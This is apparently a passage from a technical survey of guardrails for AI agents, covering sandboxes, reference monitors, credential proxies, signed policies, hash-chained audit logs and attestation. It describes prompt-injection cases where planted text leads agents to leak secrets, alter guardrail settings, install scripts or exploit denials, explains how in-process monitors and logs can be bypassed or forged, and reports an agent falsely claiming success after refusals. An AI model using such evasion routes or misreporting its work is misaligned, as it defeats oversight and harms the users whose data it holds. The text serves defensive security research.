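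The result was similar in 80 further runs, which used OpenShell as the sandbox and SafeAgents as the guard. SafeAgents combines a scanner and a model judge. With OpenShell alone, none of 12 attack runs caused harm, but the agent completed only two of four ordinary runs. With both products and the researchers' own mediator, the agent completed all four ordinary runs, but secrets leaked in two of the seven attack runs that gave a valid result. Another 12 runs in this experiment had no valid result because the judge failed to return a readable verdict.

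Singh and Srinivasa then tried to authorise the content as well as the destination. In 12 runs, they compared the sandbox's own network route, the open mediator, and a mediator restricted to exact versions of one public message. The restricted mediator blocked both attacks but also blocked both ordinary uploads, because the agent had written a line break slightly differently. After every refusal, the agent reported that it had published the message. A revised rule accepted harmless differences in formatting, and in four new runs it allowed both ordinary uploads and blocked both attacks.

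The researchers designed the revised rule after examining the failures, and it permits only one message, whose content they knew in advance. Real status reports change from day to day, so the mediator would need data labels or a detector to decide whether a new report contains a secret, and either would introduce errors.

These are small studies of a single local model, with attacks that don't adapt to the controls. The smaller set had only one ordinary task that needed an upload, so the fall from eight successes to six came from one task failing twice. Even treating the runs as independent, observing no harm in 14 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 19%, at 95% confidence. The measurement could also miss disclosures. In a separate experiment of 72 runs, the original detector missed three messages that later analysis found to contain the secret. A few cases are enough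 to show that approving a destination doesn't make the content safe, but these results can't show how often such failures occur or how well the sandbox would withstand a determined attacker.

Someone outside Anthropic reported the same problem in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed connections to them. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a planted file led the agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account through this connection. Anthropic now says that approving a domain grants every capability the domain offers. It added a proxy that accepts only requests with the virtual machine's own session token. The proxy had to sit inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish Cowork's requests from those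 of any other customer.

A shared service can act as a mediator even if nobody designed it as one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this point about the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal evaluations. The agents couldn't connect directly to the internet, but they could use a service that supplied software packages and could make outside requests on their behalf. The paper therefore regards the incident as a failure of complete mediation. It allows a reference monitor to consist of several enforcement points, provided that together they check every relevant action and the agent can't bypass them. Those checks must also cover any service that acts for the agent.

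### Establishing that no route is missing

A proof about an enforcement point usually assumes that every action reaches it. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate with proven properties, but states that they prevent harmful effects only if every effect goes through the gate. A program can search the agent's code for calls that bypass the gate. This may catch a developer's oversight, but it misses calls hidden in other companies' software or chosen while the agent runs. A stronger method uses the kernel to restrict the agent's network connections to the gate's address. The kernel doesn't need to understand the traffic to force it through the gate, but this method doesn't control effects that don't use the network.

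Counting the paths can also correct a designer's claims. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system that checks agents' tools in its kernel, claimed that all 123 of the system's paths went through a check. A later count in the running system found 59 paths, 43 of which went through a check. The author withdrew the claim and disclosed six unchecked paths among the system calls.

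## What remains of the separation when everything shares one process

An enforcement point that receives every action can still fail if the agent can change it. Suppose the travel agency's email assistant is a Python program, and its developers add a guardrail library. One module gathers evidence, another applies the policy and a third withholds tool calls. All three load into the process that runs the harness and its tools, with no barrier between them and the rest of the code.

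Developers often choose this arrangement because it takes little work. When Microsoft (2026) announced its Agent Governance Toolkit, it said governance was "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away". How much protection such a library provides depends on who or what might break the policy.

| Adversary | Evidence | Policy | Verdict | Enforcement | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only programming mistakes | Mostly reliable, and a faulty detector is easy to find | Reliable if the program has loaded it | Reliable, because the rule runs as written | Reliable for calls that the harness sends through the check | Reliable |
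| A misled model that can only propose tool calls | Mixed: the recipient is a fact, but an attacker may have influenced the text a detector reads | Reliable if no tool can change it | Follows from the evidence, right or wrong | Reliable for tools behind the check | Reliable if no tool can change the log |
| Code running with the agent's privileges | Unreliable, because the code can replace a score | Unreliable, because it can change the loaded rules | Unreliable, because it can replace the function that decides | Unreliable, because it can act without the check | Unreliable, because it can invent or delete entries |
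| The host's administrator | Unreliable, because the administrator controls the program's memory and inputs | Unreliable, because the administrator can replace the file | Unreliable, because the administrator can replace the program | Unreliable, for the same reason | Unreliable if the log stays on that host |

### Programming mistakes

The boundaries between modules are useful when nobody is attacking. A faulty detector returns a wrong score, but it is unlikely to change the threshold or the log. The agency can test the rule with invented scores and the detector with real emails to find out which is at fault.

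The division also makes a new mistake possible, because a developer can install the library that performs the check without supplying a policy. This could not happen with the single `send_email` function, which contained its own rule. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, a page of the toolkit's documentation, warns that the toolkit fails open, allowing every action, if no policy is loaded. In Microsoft's example, a developer imports the toolkit but forgets the policy files, and the dashboard shows the agent as "governed" although no rule applies to it. If an error occurs while the toolkit is evaluating a policy, however, it fails closed and denies the action.

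Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* describes a similar problem with names. If a programmer registers a tool under an unexpected name, a rule written for the usual name doesn't apply to it. For both problems, Microsoft recommends the toolkit's strict mode, which denies anything that no rule allows. In strict mode, a renamed email tool would stop working until somebody wrote a rule for it, which would annoy the agency's staff but also alert them to the problem.

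### A misled model

A planted instruction can lead a model to propose a harmful tool call, but the model produces only text and can't access the harness's memory. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies the requirements of Anderson's panel to agents and argues that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. A library in the harness is outside the model, so it can meet this condition even though it is inside the agent's program.

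FORGE enforces its verdicts through wrappers in the agent's own code, and two experiments with it support putting checks inside the program. In the first, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained instructions to send top-secret data to an outside address. When the only protection was a prompt telling the agent not to leak data, it sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three policy settings, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time.

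The other experiment involved no attack. Five agents worked together to assess whether certain drugs were associated with certain health outcomes, and they needed approval before consulting US Food and Drug Administration drug labels. Without FORGE, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none, because each blocked query led the agent to request approval and try again. The final answers were correct in all 15 trials either way.

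These experiments are small, and the first used a single fixed attack, but they are good evidence that a check can stay inside the process if the model has no other way to act. That condition is easy to overlook, and *Kairos* points out that a monitor covering only a declared set of tools does not ensure it.

A tool can also let the model change the guardrail. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a reported case in which a planted instruction led an agent to change a setting and then run a command that the monitor would otherwise have denied. The agent's tools must therefore have no write access to the policy, the guardrail's settings, the stored evidence or the log.

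Even a tool that can't touch any of these may let the model start code that the check doesn't cover. In an example from *Kairos*, a planted guide leads an agent to install a script that runs automatically when the agent commits its changes. Installing a file and committing changes are both ordinary tool calls, but the script then runs with the agent's privileges and tries to send out a secret key. Kairos stops it because its monitor sits at the sandbox boundary. A check on tool calls would have had to detect the danger when the agent wrote the file.

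The model can also learn something from a successful block. In an example from *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026), planted text leads an agent to request an employee's salary record. The monitor denies the request and returns no data, but the agent can infer from the denial that the record exists and mention this in a later message. A monitor that tracks only returned data would not flag that message.

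Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each denial as an event and treats the next tool call as possibly influenced by it, since nobody can observe how the refusal affected the model. In a test of three attacks, including one that relied on a denial influencing a later call, ARM blocked all three and a simpler monitor missed all three. The test doesn't show how often ARM would block harmless calls that follow a denial.

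The agency could instead return the same short notice for every refusal, so that the model learns less from each one. But ActPlane's results suggest that agents would then correct fewer violations, because they corrected far fewer when they received no explanation.

### Code running with the agent's privileges

Untrusted code can enter the process in several ordinary ways. The harness may load a plug-in, a tool may depend on a tampered-with package, or a tool may run model-written Python in the same interpreter as the guardrail. Such code shares memory with the guardrail and can alter any part of the guardrail. It may not need to, because the process already holds the mail password and a connection to the mail server, so the code can send an email without calling the guardrail.

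The separation between the modules is then only a convention for the people who maintain the library.

Most shell tools start code as a separate program, which is slightly safer because the operating system, depending on its settings, may keep that program out of the harness's memory. But the program usually runs under the harness's account, as the website agent's scripts do, so it has the same rights over stored passwords, the policy file and the log. Designers of kernel-level monitors plan for an attacker with this kind of access from the start. For example, *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (Galletta, 2026) assumes that the attacker can run any code in the monitored process.

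Moving the guardrail into another process under a different account would protect it from code like this, but not from the host's administrator, who controls every account. Protecting it from the administrator requires another machine or a hardware design such as KNOX. The travel agency may not need either, because its administrator works for the agency and the guardrail enforces the agency's own policy. A hotel chain that shares its guests' data with the agency might still want protection from the agency's administrator.

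### Microsoft's account of its own boundary

Some of Microsoft's descriptions of the toolkit suggest stronger protection than a library can give. In a post on the toolkit's architecture, mosiddi compares most agent frameworks to a computer on which every process runs as root, the account with unlimited rights. The post calls the toolkit the kernel for AI agents. The toolkit places each agent in one of four "execution rings" according to a trust score. If an agent tries an operation reserved for a higher ring, the toolkit blocks it, "just like a userspace process trying to access kernel memory".

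In an ordinary computer, the processor itself keeps user programs out of kernel memory. The toolkit's rings depend on code that runs before an action. The comparison therefore works for actions that an agent proposes through the toolkit, but not for code that shares a process with it. By default, agents with a score of at least 900 out of 1,000 also have permission to modify policies, so the policy would not be independent of them even if the toolkit ran on a separate machine.

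The toolkit's technical documentation is much clearer about this. According to Microsoft's *Architecture*, terms such as "kernel" and "signals" are a metaphor, and the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter. Microsoft adds that every Python-based agent framework has the same trust boundary. The comparison is fair, but this boundary leaves a hostile package in the interpreter on the same side as the policy engine.

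The limitations page likewise describes the toolkit as "application-layer middleware", not kernel or hardware isolation. The threat model lists four trust boundaries between the agent and, respectively, the people who direct it, other agents, its tools, and platform services such as package registries and release systems. It lists no boundary between the agent's own code and the policy engine.

For high-security deployments, Microsoft recommends running each agent in a separate container "with the governance middleware inside". The container isolates a compromised agent from other agents and from most of the host, and its network rules stay in force whatever happens to the middleware. But it doesn't protect the middleware from the agent, because both are inside it. If hostile code ran in the travel assistant's process, the container might stop it from reaching the agency's accounts system.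 The code could still switch off the rule on personal data and email a passport number, because the container has to let the assistant connect to the mail server.

Microsoft also suggests additions outside the agent's process, which provide isolation that the library can't provide itself. They include an external log store, network policies, and an operating system command that supplements the toolkit's own stop signals by ending the agent's process.

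The label "high-security" is a poor guide to which systems need to isolate their guardrails. A hobbyist's coding agent that downloads and runs new packages all day is far more likely to bring untrusted code into reach of its guardrail than a bank's email assistant with only three carefully written tools.

### Inlined reference monitors

Some monitors do withstand hostile code in the same process. A program called a rewriter can insert security checks among another program's instructions, which produces an inlined reference monitor. Erlingsson and Schneider described one for Java in 2000. The checks are trustworthy because the program can't get around them. This requires the rewriter to process all code before it runs, including anything the program loads later. The program must also be unable to jump past a check or write to the memory where the monitor keeps its data.

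For machine code, one way to achieve this is software fault isolation. The rewriter gives the program a region of memory in which every address begins with the same bits. Before each instruction that writes to an address *a*, it inserts a calculation that replaces *a* with

*a*′ = (*a* ∧ *m*) ∨ *b*

where ∧ and ∨ work bit by bit, *m* keeps only the last part of the address, and *b* supplies the fixed first part. The same idea in decimal would confine a program to addresses 7000 to 7999 by keeping the last three digits and putting a 7 in front. A write to 7250 goes ahead unchanged. An attempt to write to 3250, where the monitor keeps its policy, also ends up at 7250. The program may damage its own data but can't damage the monitor's.

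The rewriter restricts jumps in a similar way, so the program can't skip a check by jumping to the instruction after it. It also removes direct system calls, so the program can access files and the network only through the monitor. A separate verifier can then confirm that all the added instructions are present. This verifier can be much smaller than the rewriter, and if it is correct, a fault in the rewriter can't cause the system to run unsafe code.

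A safe language can provide much of the same protection. Java's virtual machine rejects code that treats an arbitrary number as the location of an object or uses another class's private fields without permission. An inlined monitor for Java can therefore keep its data in private fields, as long as the system also restricts features that bypass these rules, such as code written in other languages. Similarly, an agent harness can load an untrusted tool as a module in WebAssembly, a format for portable programs. The module can use only its own memory and the functions and data that the harness gives it. Boebert's Guard achieves a comparable result by using hardware to change a single process's memory permissions as it passes from one layer to the next.

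Palumbo and colleagues compare FORGE with inlined reference monitors, which it resembles mainly in where it places its checks. FORGE wraps the functions that run tools in several agent frameworks, along with two common Python libraries for web requests. It doesn't rewrite the rest of the program or stop other code from changing the wrappers, so Palumbo and colleagues include the wrappers in the trusted computing base. Their guarantee excludes policies that authorise actions that could alter the policy or the process's state, and it doesn't cover code that opens a network connection without the wrapped libraries.

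### Ordinary hooks in Python and JavaScript

A framework's hook works only if the framework calls it and acts on the result. In Python, other code in the same interpreter can usually replace functions and modules while the program is running. Names that begin with an underscore are private only by convention. Python packages can also include compiled code with direct access to the process's memory.

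JavaScript gives a careful programmer more ways to protect data from other code in the same process. Other code can't read a function's local variables unless the function exposes them, and a program can freeze an object so that its properties can't be changed. Hardened versions of the language use these features to isolate untrusted code. But the packages that an ordinary JavaScript agent imports share most of their objects with the rest of the program and, by default, have the same access to files and the network.

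Installing a hook doesn't rewrite the other code in the process in either language. That code can bypass the hook by never calling the framework's tool function or, if it has sufficient access, by replacing the hook. A developer could build an inlined monitor for a restricted version of either language, but would have to give up some of the packages that make these languages attractive for agents.

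### A signed or read-only policy

An agency that keeps its guardrail in the agent's process can still move some parts out of the agent's reach. The policy file is the easiest to protect. The agency can have another account own the file and give the agent's account read-only access. Neither a misled model with a file-editing tool nor a program the agent starts could then change the file.

Alternatively, whoever is responsible for the policy can sign it with a private key that the agent's machine doesn't hold. The library checks the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. An attacker could still edit the file but couldn't produce a valid signature for the new version.

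Signing the policy is not enough on its own. An old policy still has a valid signature, so the library should also check that the version is current. A missing policy must lead to a denial. Otherwise, under the toolkit's default, deleting the file would remove every restriction that a forged policy could have removed. The protection should also cover any setting that switches the guardrail off or puts it in a permissive mode.

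None of this protects the rules after they have loaded. The library copies them into the process's memory, where hostile code can change them without touching the file. Such code could also replace the function that checks the signature. A signed policy therefore defends well against mistakes and misled models but poorly against hostile code in the process.

### A remote decision point with a local enforcer

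The agency could go further and move the whole decision to another process or machine, as FORGE does. FORGE's wrapper suspends a proposed action, sends a description of it to a separate policy engine and waits for the verdict. The engine checks the caller's identity itself, using a certificate, a login token or an API key. The agent's program therefore can't impersonate another user by changing a name in the request, although it could still misuse any valid credential it holds.

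Mosiddi describes a similar arrangement for Microsoft's toolkit, in which the policy engine runs in a "sidecar", a second container next to the agent's. In one example, the agent OpenClaw runs in one container and communicates with the toolkit in the other. This is safer than running the middleware in the agent's container, because hostile code in the agent can't edit the sidecar's memory or files unless the two containers share them.

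With this arrangement, the policy and the code that applies it can both be safe from the agent. But if the program that carries out the verdict stays where it was, the agency's email check looks like this:

```
verdict = ask_policy_service(call)     # the service decides elsewhere
if verdict == "permit":                # the agent's process checks the answer
    mail_server.send(call)             # the agent's process sends the email
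```

Even if the service correctly returns "deny", the program that receives the answer still has the mail password. Hostile code in that program can ignore the denial and send the email, send it without asking, or ask about a harmless email and send a different one. The service's log would contain a denial in the first case, no entry in the second, and an accurate record of the request about the harmless email, which was never sent, in the third.

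Microsoft's Agent Control Specification divides the work in the same way, with the host program supplying the snapshot and carrying out the verdict. A compromised host could ignore a "deny". It could also misreport the history in the snapshot, which could lead even an intact policy engine to the wrong verdict.

FORGE also depends on the agent's process for evidence, because it builds its graph from events that the wrappers report. The engine waits for reported events before it decides, but it cannot wait for an event that hostile code has withheld.

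A remote decision point is still useful if the agency trusts the assistant's code. Several applications can share one policy, and a file-editing tool in the assistant can't change it. The engine can also keep its own log of requests and verdicts. But the engine can't control the action unless the agency moves the enforcer as well.

### Credentials held by a separate proxy

If an action needs a password or key, the agency can move enforcement out of the assistant's process by moving the credential out. The mail gateway considered earlier does this. It is a proxy, and only it holds the mail password. It can share a machine with the assistant and still resist code running there, as long as it runs under a different account. Hostile code in the assistant can disable every check in its own process, but the mail server will reject any message sent without the password.

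OpenShell's proxy inserts credentials in this way. FORGE's monitor can do something similar for web requests by adding a credential on the server side after approving the request. Alternatively, the tool's own gateway can require a signed permission for each action, as in Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system. The decision point can then be anywhere, because the gateway rejects any call without a valid permission, whatever the agent's process does with the verdict.

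The proxy has to check what the agent would use the password for. If it logs in for every message it receives, the password stays secret but hostile code can send any email. A proxy that checks each message still depends on the assistant to report whether an employee asked for it.

The agency must also find every other copy of the credential. A developer may have left the mail password in a configuration file, or the assistant may still hold a token from an earlier task. Microsoft's toolkit doesn't track the credentials an agent holds or revoke them when a task ends. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who compromises the agent during the second task also gains access to email. Microsoft recommends short-lived credentials from an external secret manager, which limit how long a stolen token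 works. A proxy could avoid the problem for email by never giving the agent a token and refusing its messages after the first task ends.

Hostile code can delete the assistant's local files or post a guest's details to a public website without any credential. Controlling these actions requires something outside the process, such as a sandbox, to limit the code's access to files and the network.

A gateway to the agent's tools can extend the proxy's protection beyond email. Microsoft describes the toolkit as a layer between the agent's client program and the tool servers, and argues that mature systems don't rely on applications to "do the right thing" around sensitive resources. If the agency runs this layer as a separate process, and only that process can log in to the tool servers, the assistant can't use those servers without passing the check. If the agency loads the layer into the assistant's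 own program and leaves the credentials there, it is again relying on that program not to bypass the check.

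## Whether anyone can check that the guardrail ran as recorded

Suppose a guest complains that the travel agency emailed her passport number to a stranger, and the agency replies that a separate proxy checks every message. The guest and her lawyer weren't there when the email went out, so they can examine only the record the agency kept.

That record differs from the evidence behind the decision, even when both contain the same number. The detector's score of 0.83 was evidence when the decision point compared it with 0.7. The log entry "score 0.83" is a later claim that this happened. A wrong score can cause a wrong decision even if the log is accurate, while a false log entry doesn't change the decision but misleads whoever investigates it.

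### What a record needs for replay

To replay a decision, an auditor applies the policy again to the recorded facts and compares the verdicts. *Replay* doesn't rerun the agent or send anything. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, calls a record complete if an auditor can do this without the agent's reasoning or access to live systems. For the hotel email, the record would need these parts:

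| Part | Entry for the hotel email | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Send email, with the recipient's address and a hash of the message | The auditor can't tell which email the verdict concerns |
| Evidence | Score of 0.83 from version 4 of the detector at 10:02; hotel absent from the approved list copied at 09:00 | The rule has no inputs, and nobody can tell whether the list was out of date |
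| Policy | Version 12, with a threshold of 0.7 | The auditor may apply today's threshold to last year's email |
| Verdict | Deny | The auditor has nothing to compare the replay with |
| Enforcement | Call withheld | The email may have gone out despite the denial |

Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the minimum audit fields in one current internet draft include the requested action but not its arguments, such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent asked to send an email, but not to whom.

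The enforcement entry has to come from whatever carried out the verdict. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), each enforcement component reports whether it succeeded, failed or only partly carried out its instruction, and the system joins these reports to the original decision. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) recommends recording refused attempts too, because these records show what the system blocked and why.

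An auditor can answer more questions from a fuller record. *Brain API* (2026) compares its own decision records with ordinary log entries that contain one request and one verdict. Of the six questions the paper poses for an auditor, all six could be answered from its records and two from the log entries. A check using only the records, without the policies, also reproduced all 10 decisions tested. But the check relies on the recorded list of options that passed the policy, so it can detect a wrong choice among those options but not a wrongly applied policy.

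### Replaying a ledger and replaying a model's verdict

A language model's decision is harder to replay. ClawHub, a public registry of skills (folders of instructions that agents can install), has a language model rate each skill as clean, suspicious or malicious before publication. To repeat a rating, an auditor would need the same version of the model and might still get a different answer.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) adds a check at the moment an agent acts. Its system, OATS, uses fixed rules to sort each command into one of 33 classes, such as destructive commands. A ledger then counts how many times in a row a person has approved that class of action on that resource. A rejection resets the count to zero. By default, OATS stops asking for approval after ten approvals, except for 13 dangerous classes, where it never stops asking. An auditor can replay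 the ledger by counting again, without using a model. When Taneja and Weber classified 200 commands in two ledgers with different histories, every command got the same class in both.

This kind of replay has limits. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells OATS, disclose most of them. The rules have changed between releases, so the record must include the software version. OATS reports each class in a sentence meant for people, so a replay program could misread the class if the wording changes. The rules are also proprietary, so an outsider can run them but not read them.

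Replaying a decision reproduces any mistake in it. Taneja and Weber rewrote commands in eight ways that left their effects unchanged, and OATS classified an average of 52% correctly. An auditor who replayed the other cases would get the same wrong class. Recounting the approvals also can't justify the threshold of ten. If an agent's true failure rate is 25.9%, the chance of ten clean runs is 0.741¹⁰, or about 5%, so ten approvals can't rule out such a rate at 95% confidence.

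### A hash-chained log

Someone who can edit the log can make a replay agree with almost anything. The agency could change the hotel email's score from 0.83 to 0.63 and its verdict to "permit", and the two would match. A hash chain makes later edits like this detectable. Each entry *R*ᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ∥ *R*ᵢ)

Here ∥ means that the program joins the two pieces of text before hashing them. A log of three emails might look like this, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

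| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hotel not on approved list, score 0.83, denied | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | Airline on approved list, score 0.91, permitted | a41f | 7c02 |
| 3 | Guest not on approved list, score 0.12, permitted | 7c02 | e9b8 |

Suppose someone changes the first verdict to "permitted". The hash of that entry becomes 5d30, which doesn't match the a41f stored in entry 2. They can hide this by recalculating every later hash, which might change the last one from e9b8 to 1b66. The new chain is consistent, so only a person who kept e9b8 somewhere else can detect the change. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues give the same warning about VeriWeave's log.

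Removing the newest entries is even easier. Without entry 3, the first two still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for screen-sharing assistants, acknowledges that its log checker accepts a log shortened this way.

The agency should therefore send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which describes a guardrail for robots, notes that the interval determines how much recent history could disappear without being detected immediately. It suggests sending the hash after every privileged action in high-risk settings. The chain adds little overhead. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a measured delay of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event.

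A log of blocked emails could itself leak passport numbers. *Mandato* (2026) describes a log that stores hashes of sensitive values, so that the agency can reveal a value later and prove that it is the original. *aiAuthZ* keeps the encrypted contents for a limited period and then erases them. The chain can still be verified afterwards because it depends on hashes of the contents. An auditor can also still apply the rule to the score of 0.83, but can't run the detector on the message again.

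### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the program wrote, whether or not it is true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered a coding harness so that it kept a false record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left the model's reply out of the record, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check.

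Records can also be incomplete when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and prompts the model to send just one. It records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record was missing calls of this kind or one other kind. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

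Reading the records more carefully doesn't reliably reveal whether they have been altered. When Dai and colleagues made careful changes to 115 records, one language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals.

The proposed remedy is a ledger that a separate program writes outside the harness. The program logs all traffic with the model, the processes that start and the files that change. A second program then compares the ledger with the harness's record and looks for anything that appears in only one of them. This comparison exposed all 28 false records. On runs with GPT-5.5, using comparison rules fixed in advance, it detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones.

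The ledger needs to cover actions as well as conversation. In one experiment, the harness reported to both the model and the record that a failed software test had passed, so the log of model traffic contained the same false result. The operating system's exit code showed the failure in all 11 runs where this happened. Guardscope similarly relied on outside evidence when it compared controls with kernel-level records.

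These experiments concern records of coding sessions, not a guardrail's verdicts, but a guardrail inside the harness has the same weakness because the program being checked writes the log. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify its log's completeness without trusting the operator. The chain can support this claim for entries that an outside timestamp already covers, but not for an action that was never logged.

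Zhao explains what an auditor can conclude from several logs. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Zhao first makes the claim precise: before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm in March, a person had approved the recipient and the attachment. The auditor has the agent's log, a separate server's log of approvals, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

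Both the agent's log and the gateway's log show an email to a press address, and the approval log, which is complete for that period, contains no approval for it. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the policy requires an approval from the separate server. This email alone refutes the firm's claim, whatever other records are missing. The auditor can't determine whether anyone approved another email, because the firm has lost an hour of the approval log. The gateway's log also shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log shows only three. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the same account.

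Confirming the claim that an agent sent no email without approval is much harder than refuting it. Even if every email in the agent's log has an approval, the agent could have sent another without approval and left it out of the log. The log alone therefore cannot confirm the claim. The auditor needs an independent record that would have captured any such email, such as the log of a gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through.

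The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

A customer who uses somebody else's agent usually can't inspect these logs, and the developer may want to keep the agent's design secret. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use attestation to prove to the customer that an answer passed through a particular guardrail.

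The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and returns. The wrapper starts in a protected area of an Amazon server, and Amazon's platform computes *m*, a hash of the program. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so *m* doesn't cover it. When a user sends a question *x* and the agent produces a response *r*, the wrapper computes

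*d* = H(*x*, *r*)

The platform then signs a document containing *m* and *d* with a key that the developer doesn't control. The user verifies Amazon's signature, checks that *m* matches the value computed from the published code, and checks that *d* matches a hash of the question and response. If all three checks succeed, the user knows that this response to this question came from a program containing the published guardrail. Jin and colleagues simulated 210 changes to the guardrail's code, the signed document and the response, and the checks detected all of them.

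The tests used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and two guardrails. Running in the protected area made the guardrails 28% to 30% slower and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Creating the signed document took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5. The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one that could run the agent, mainly because the protected area needs more memory.

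Jin and colleagues warn that their proof isn't a proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the platform would sign a document for the responses the guardrail missed too. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent to get past it. If the agent can run commands inside the protected area, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.

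Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside company's servers during the experiment. The attestation therefore covered the code that requested a judgement but not the model that produced it, and the user had to trust that company as well as Amazon. The attestation document also covers only the response it comes with, so a user cannot tell from it whether the developer is running an unguarded copy of the agent elsewhere.

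Signatures can also cover evidence. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that outside institutions sign the facts they supply, so that a third party can check each signature and apply the policy again. If a hotel registry signed the address used in an email, an auditor could confirm where the address came from. The address could still be wrong, and a policy that allowed sending guests' passport numbers there could still be bad.

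### Controls that need human records

Some requirements can't be checked by replaying individual decisions. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for working out which parts of a standard or company policy belong in a runtime guardrail. It begins by rewriting each requirement as a list of seven items:

κ = ⟨*a*, *x*, *r*, φ, δ, ε, *o*⟩

Each rule specifies who acts (*a*), the kind of action (*x*), the resource it affects (*r*), the condition (φ), the decision (δ), the record to keep (ε) and the person or department responsible (*o*). The organisation then considers whether the harm must be prevented in advance, whether software can observe the relevant facts in time, and whether the rule is precise enough to apply without much judgement. Runtime checks are also more suitable when mistakes are hard to undo and the log can clearly show what happened.

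Koch assigns each requirement to one or more of four layers. The governance layer sets goals, exceptions and responsibility. The design layer limits which tools and permissions the agent has, the runtime layer checks actions, and the assurance layer covers audits and monitoring. Unclear or high-impact decisions go to a person. Koch applies the method to an agent that buys supplies for a company:

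| Requirement | Main controls | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | Limited supplier directory and a runtime check | Signed trace of the lookup, decision and order |
| Purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval | Runtime approval step | Approval, with the person's identity and the time |
| The agent uses only the systems it needs | Limited credentials and runtime authorisation | Permissions issued, accesses and denials |
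| Supplier rankings are fair, explainable and open to challenge | Design of the ranking, audits and human review | Audit reports, explanations and a register of exceptions |
| Every change can be traced and replayed | Runtime logging and later review | Tool calls, arguments, results and verdicts |

A guardrail can stop an order to an unapproved supplier, but an auditor can seldom tell from a single ranking whether the company treats suppliers fairly. The auditor would have to compare many rankings and find out what happened when suppliers objected. Similarly, when the travel agency promises a "reasonable" refund, a guardrail can send large refunds to a manager, but somebody has to review months of cases to find out whether managers treat similar customers alike. Koch illustrates the method with this one example and hasn't tested whether it helps organisations choose better controls.

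Software can log approvals perfectly, but an auditor also needs records about the people who gave them. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a plainly dangerous command, and a log would list each of these approvals as genuine. To judge what they were worth, an auditor would need to know what each person saw, how many requests they had to handle in an hour, and whether they felt free to refuse.

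## What separation costs in useful work, time and attention

Each approval in an auditor's log also interrupted someone, and these interruptions become less useful as they accumulate. According to Anthropic's own figures, Claude Code users accept 97% of its permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Paid testers in the company's study refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found the same habit among software practitioners, some of whom skipped the review when they were short of time.

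*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that all relied on frequent permission requests. Many users respond by switching them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. Users' review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those, users had let the agent run everything without asking.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval requests, because an agent that can't do much damage needs less supervision. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's claim that its sandbox cut these requests by 84%. This figure comes from the vendor and doesn't include the time people spend configuring the sandbox for each new tool.

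Fixed rules should also save attention, since a person decides once instead of every time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through the same 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second relied on a model's review, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

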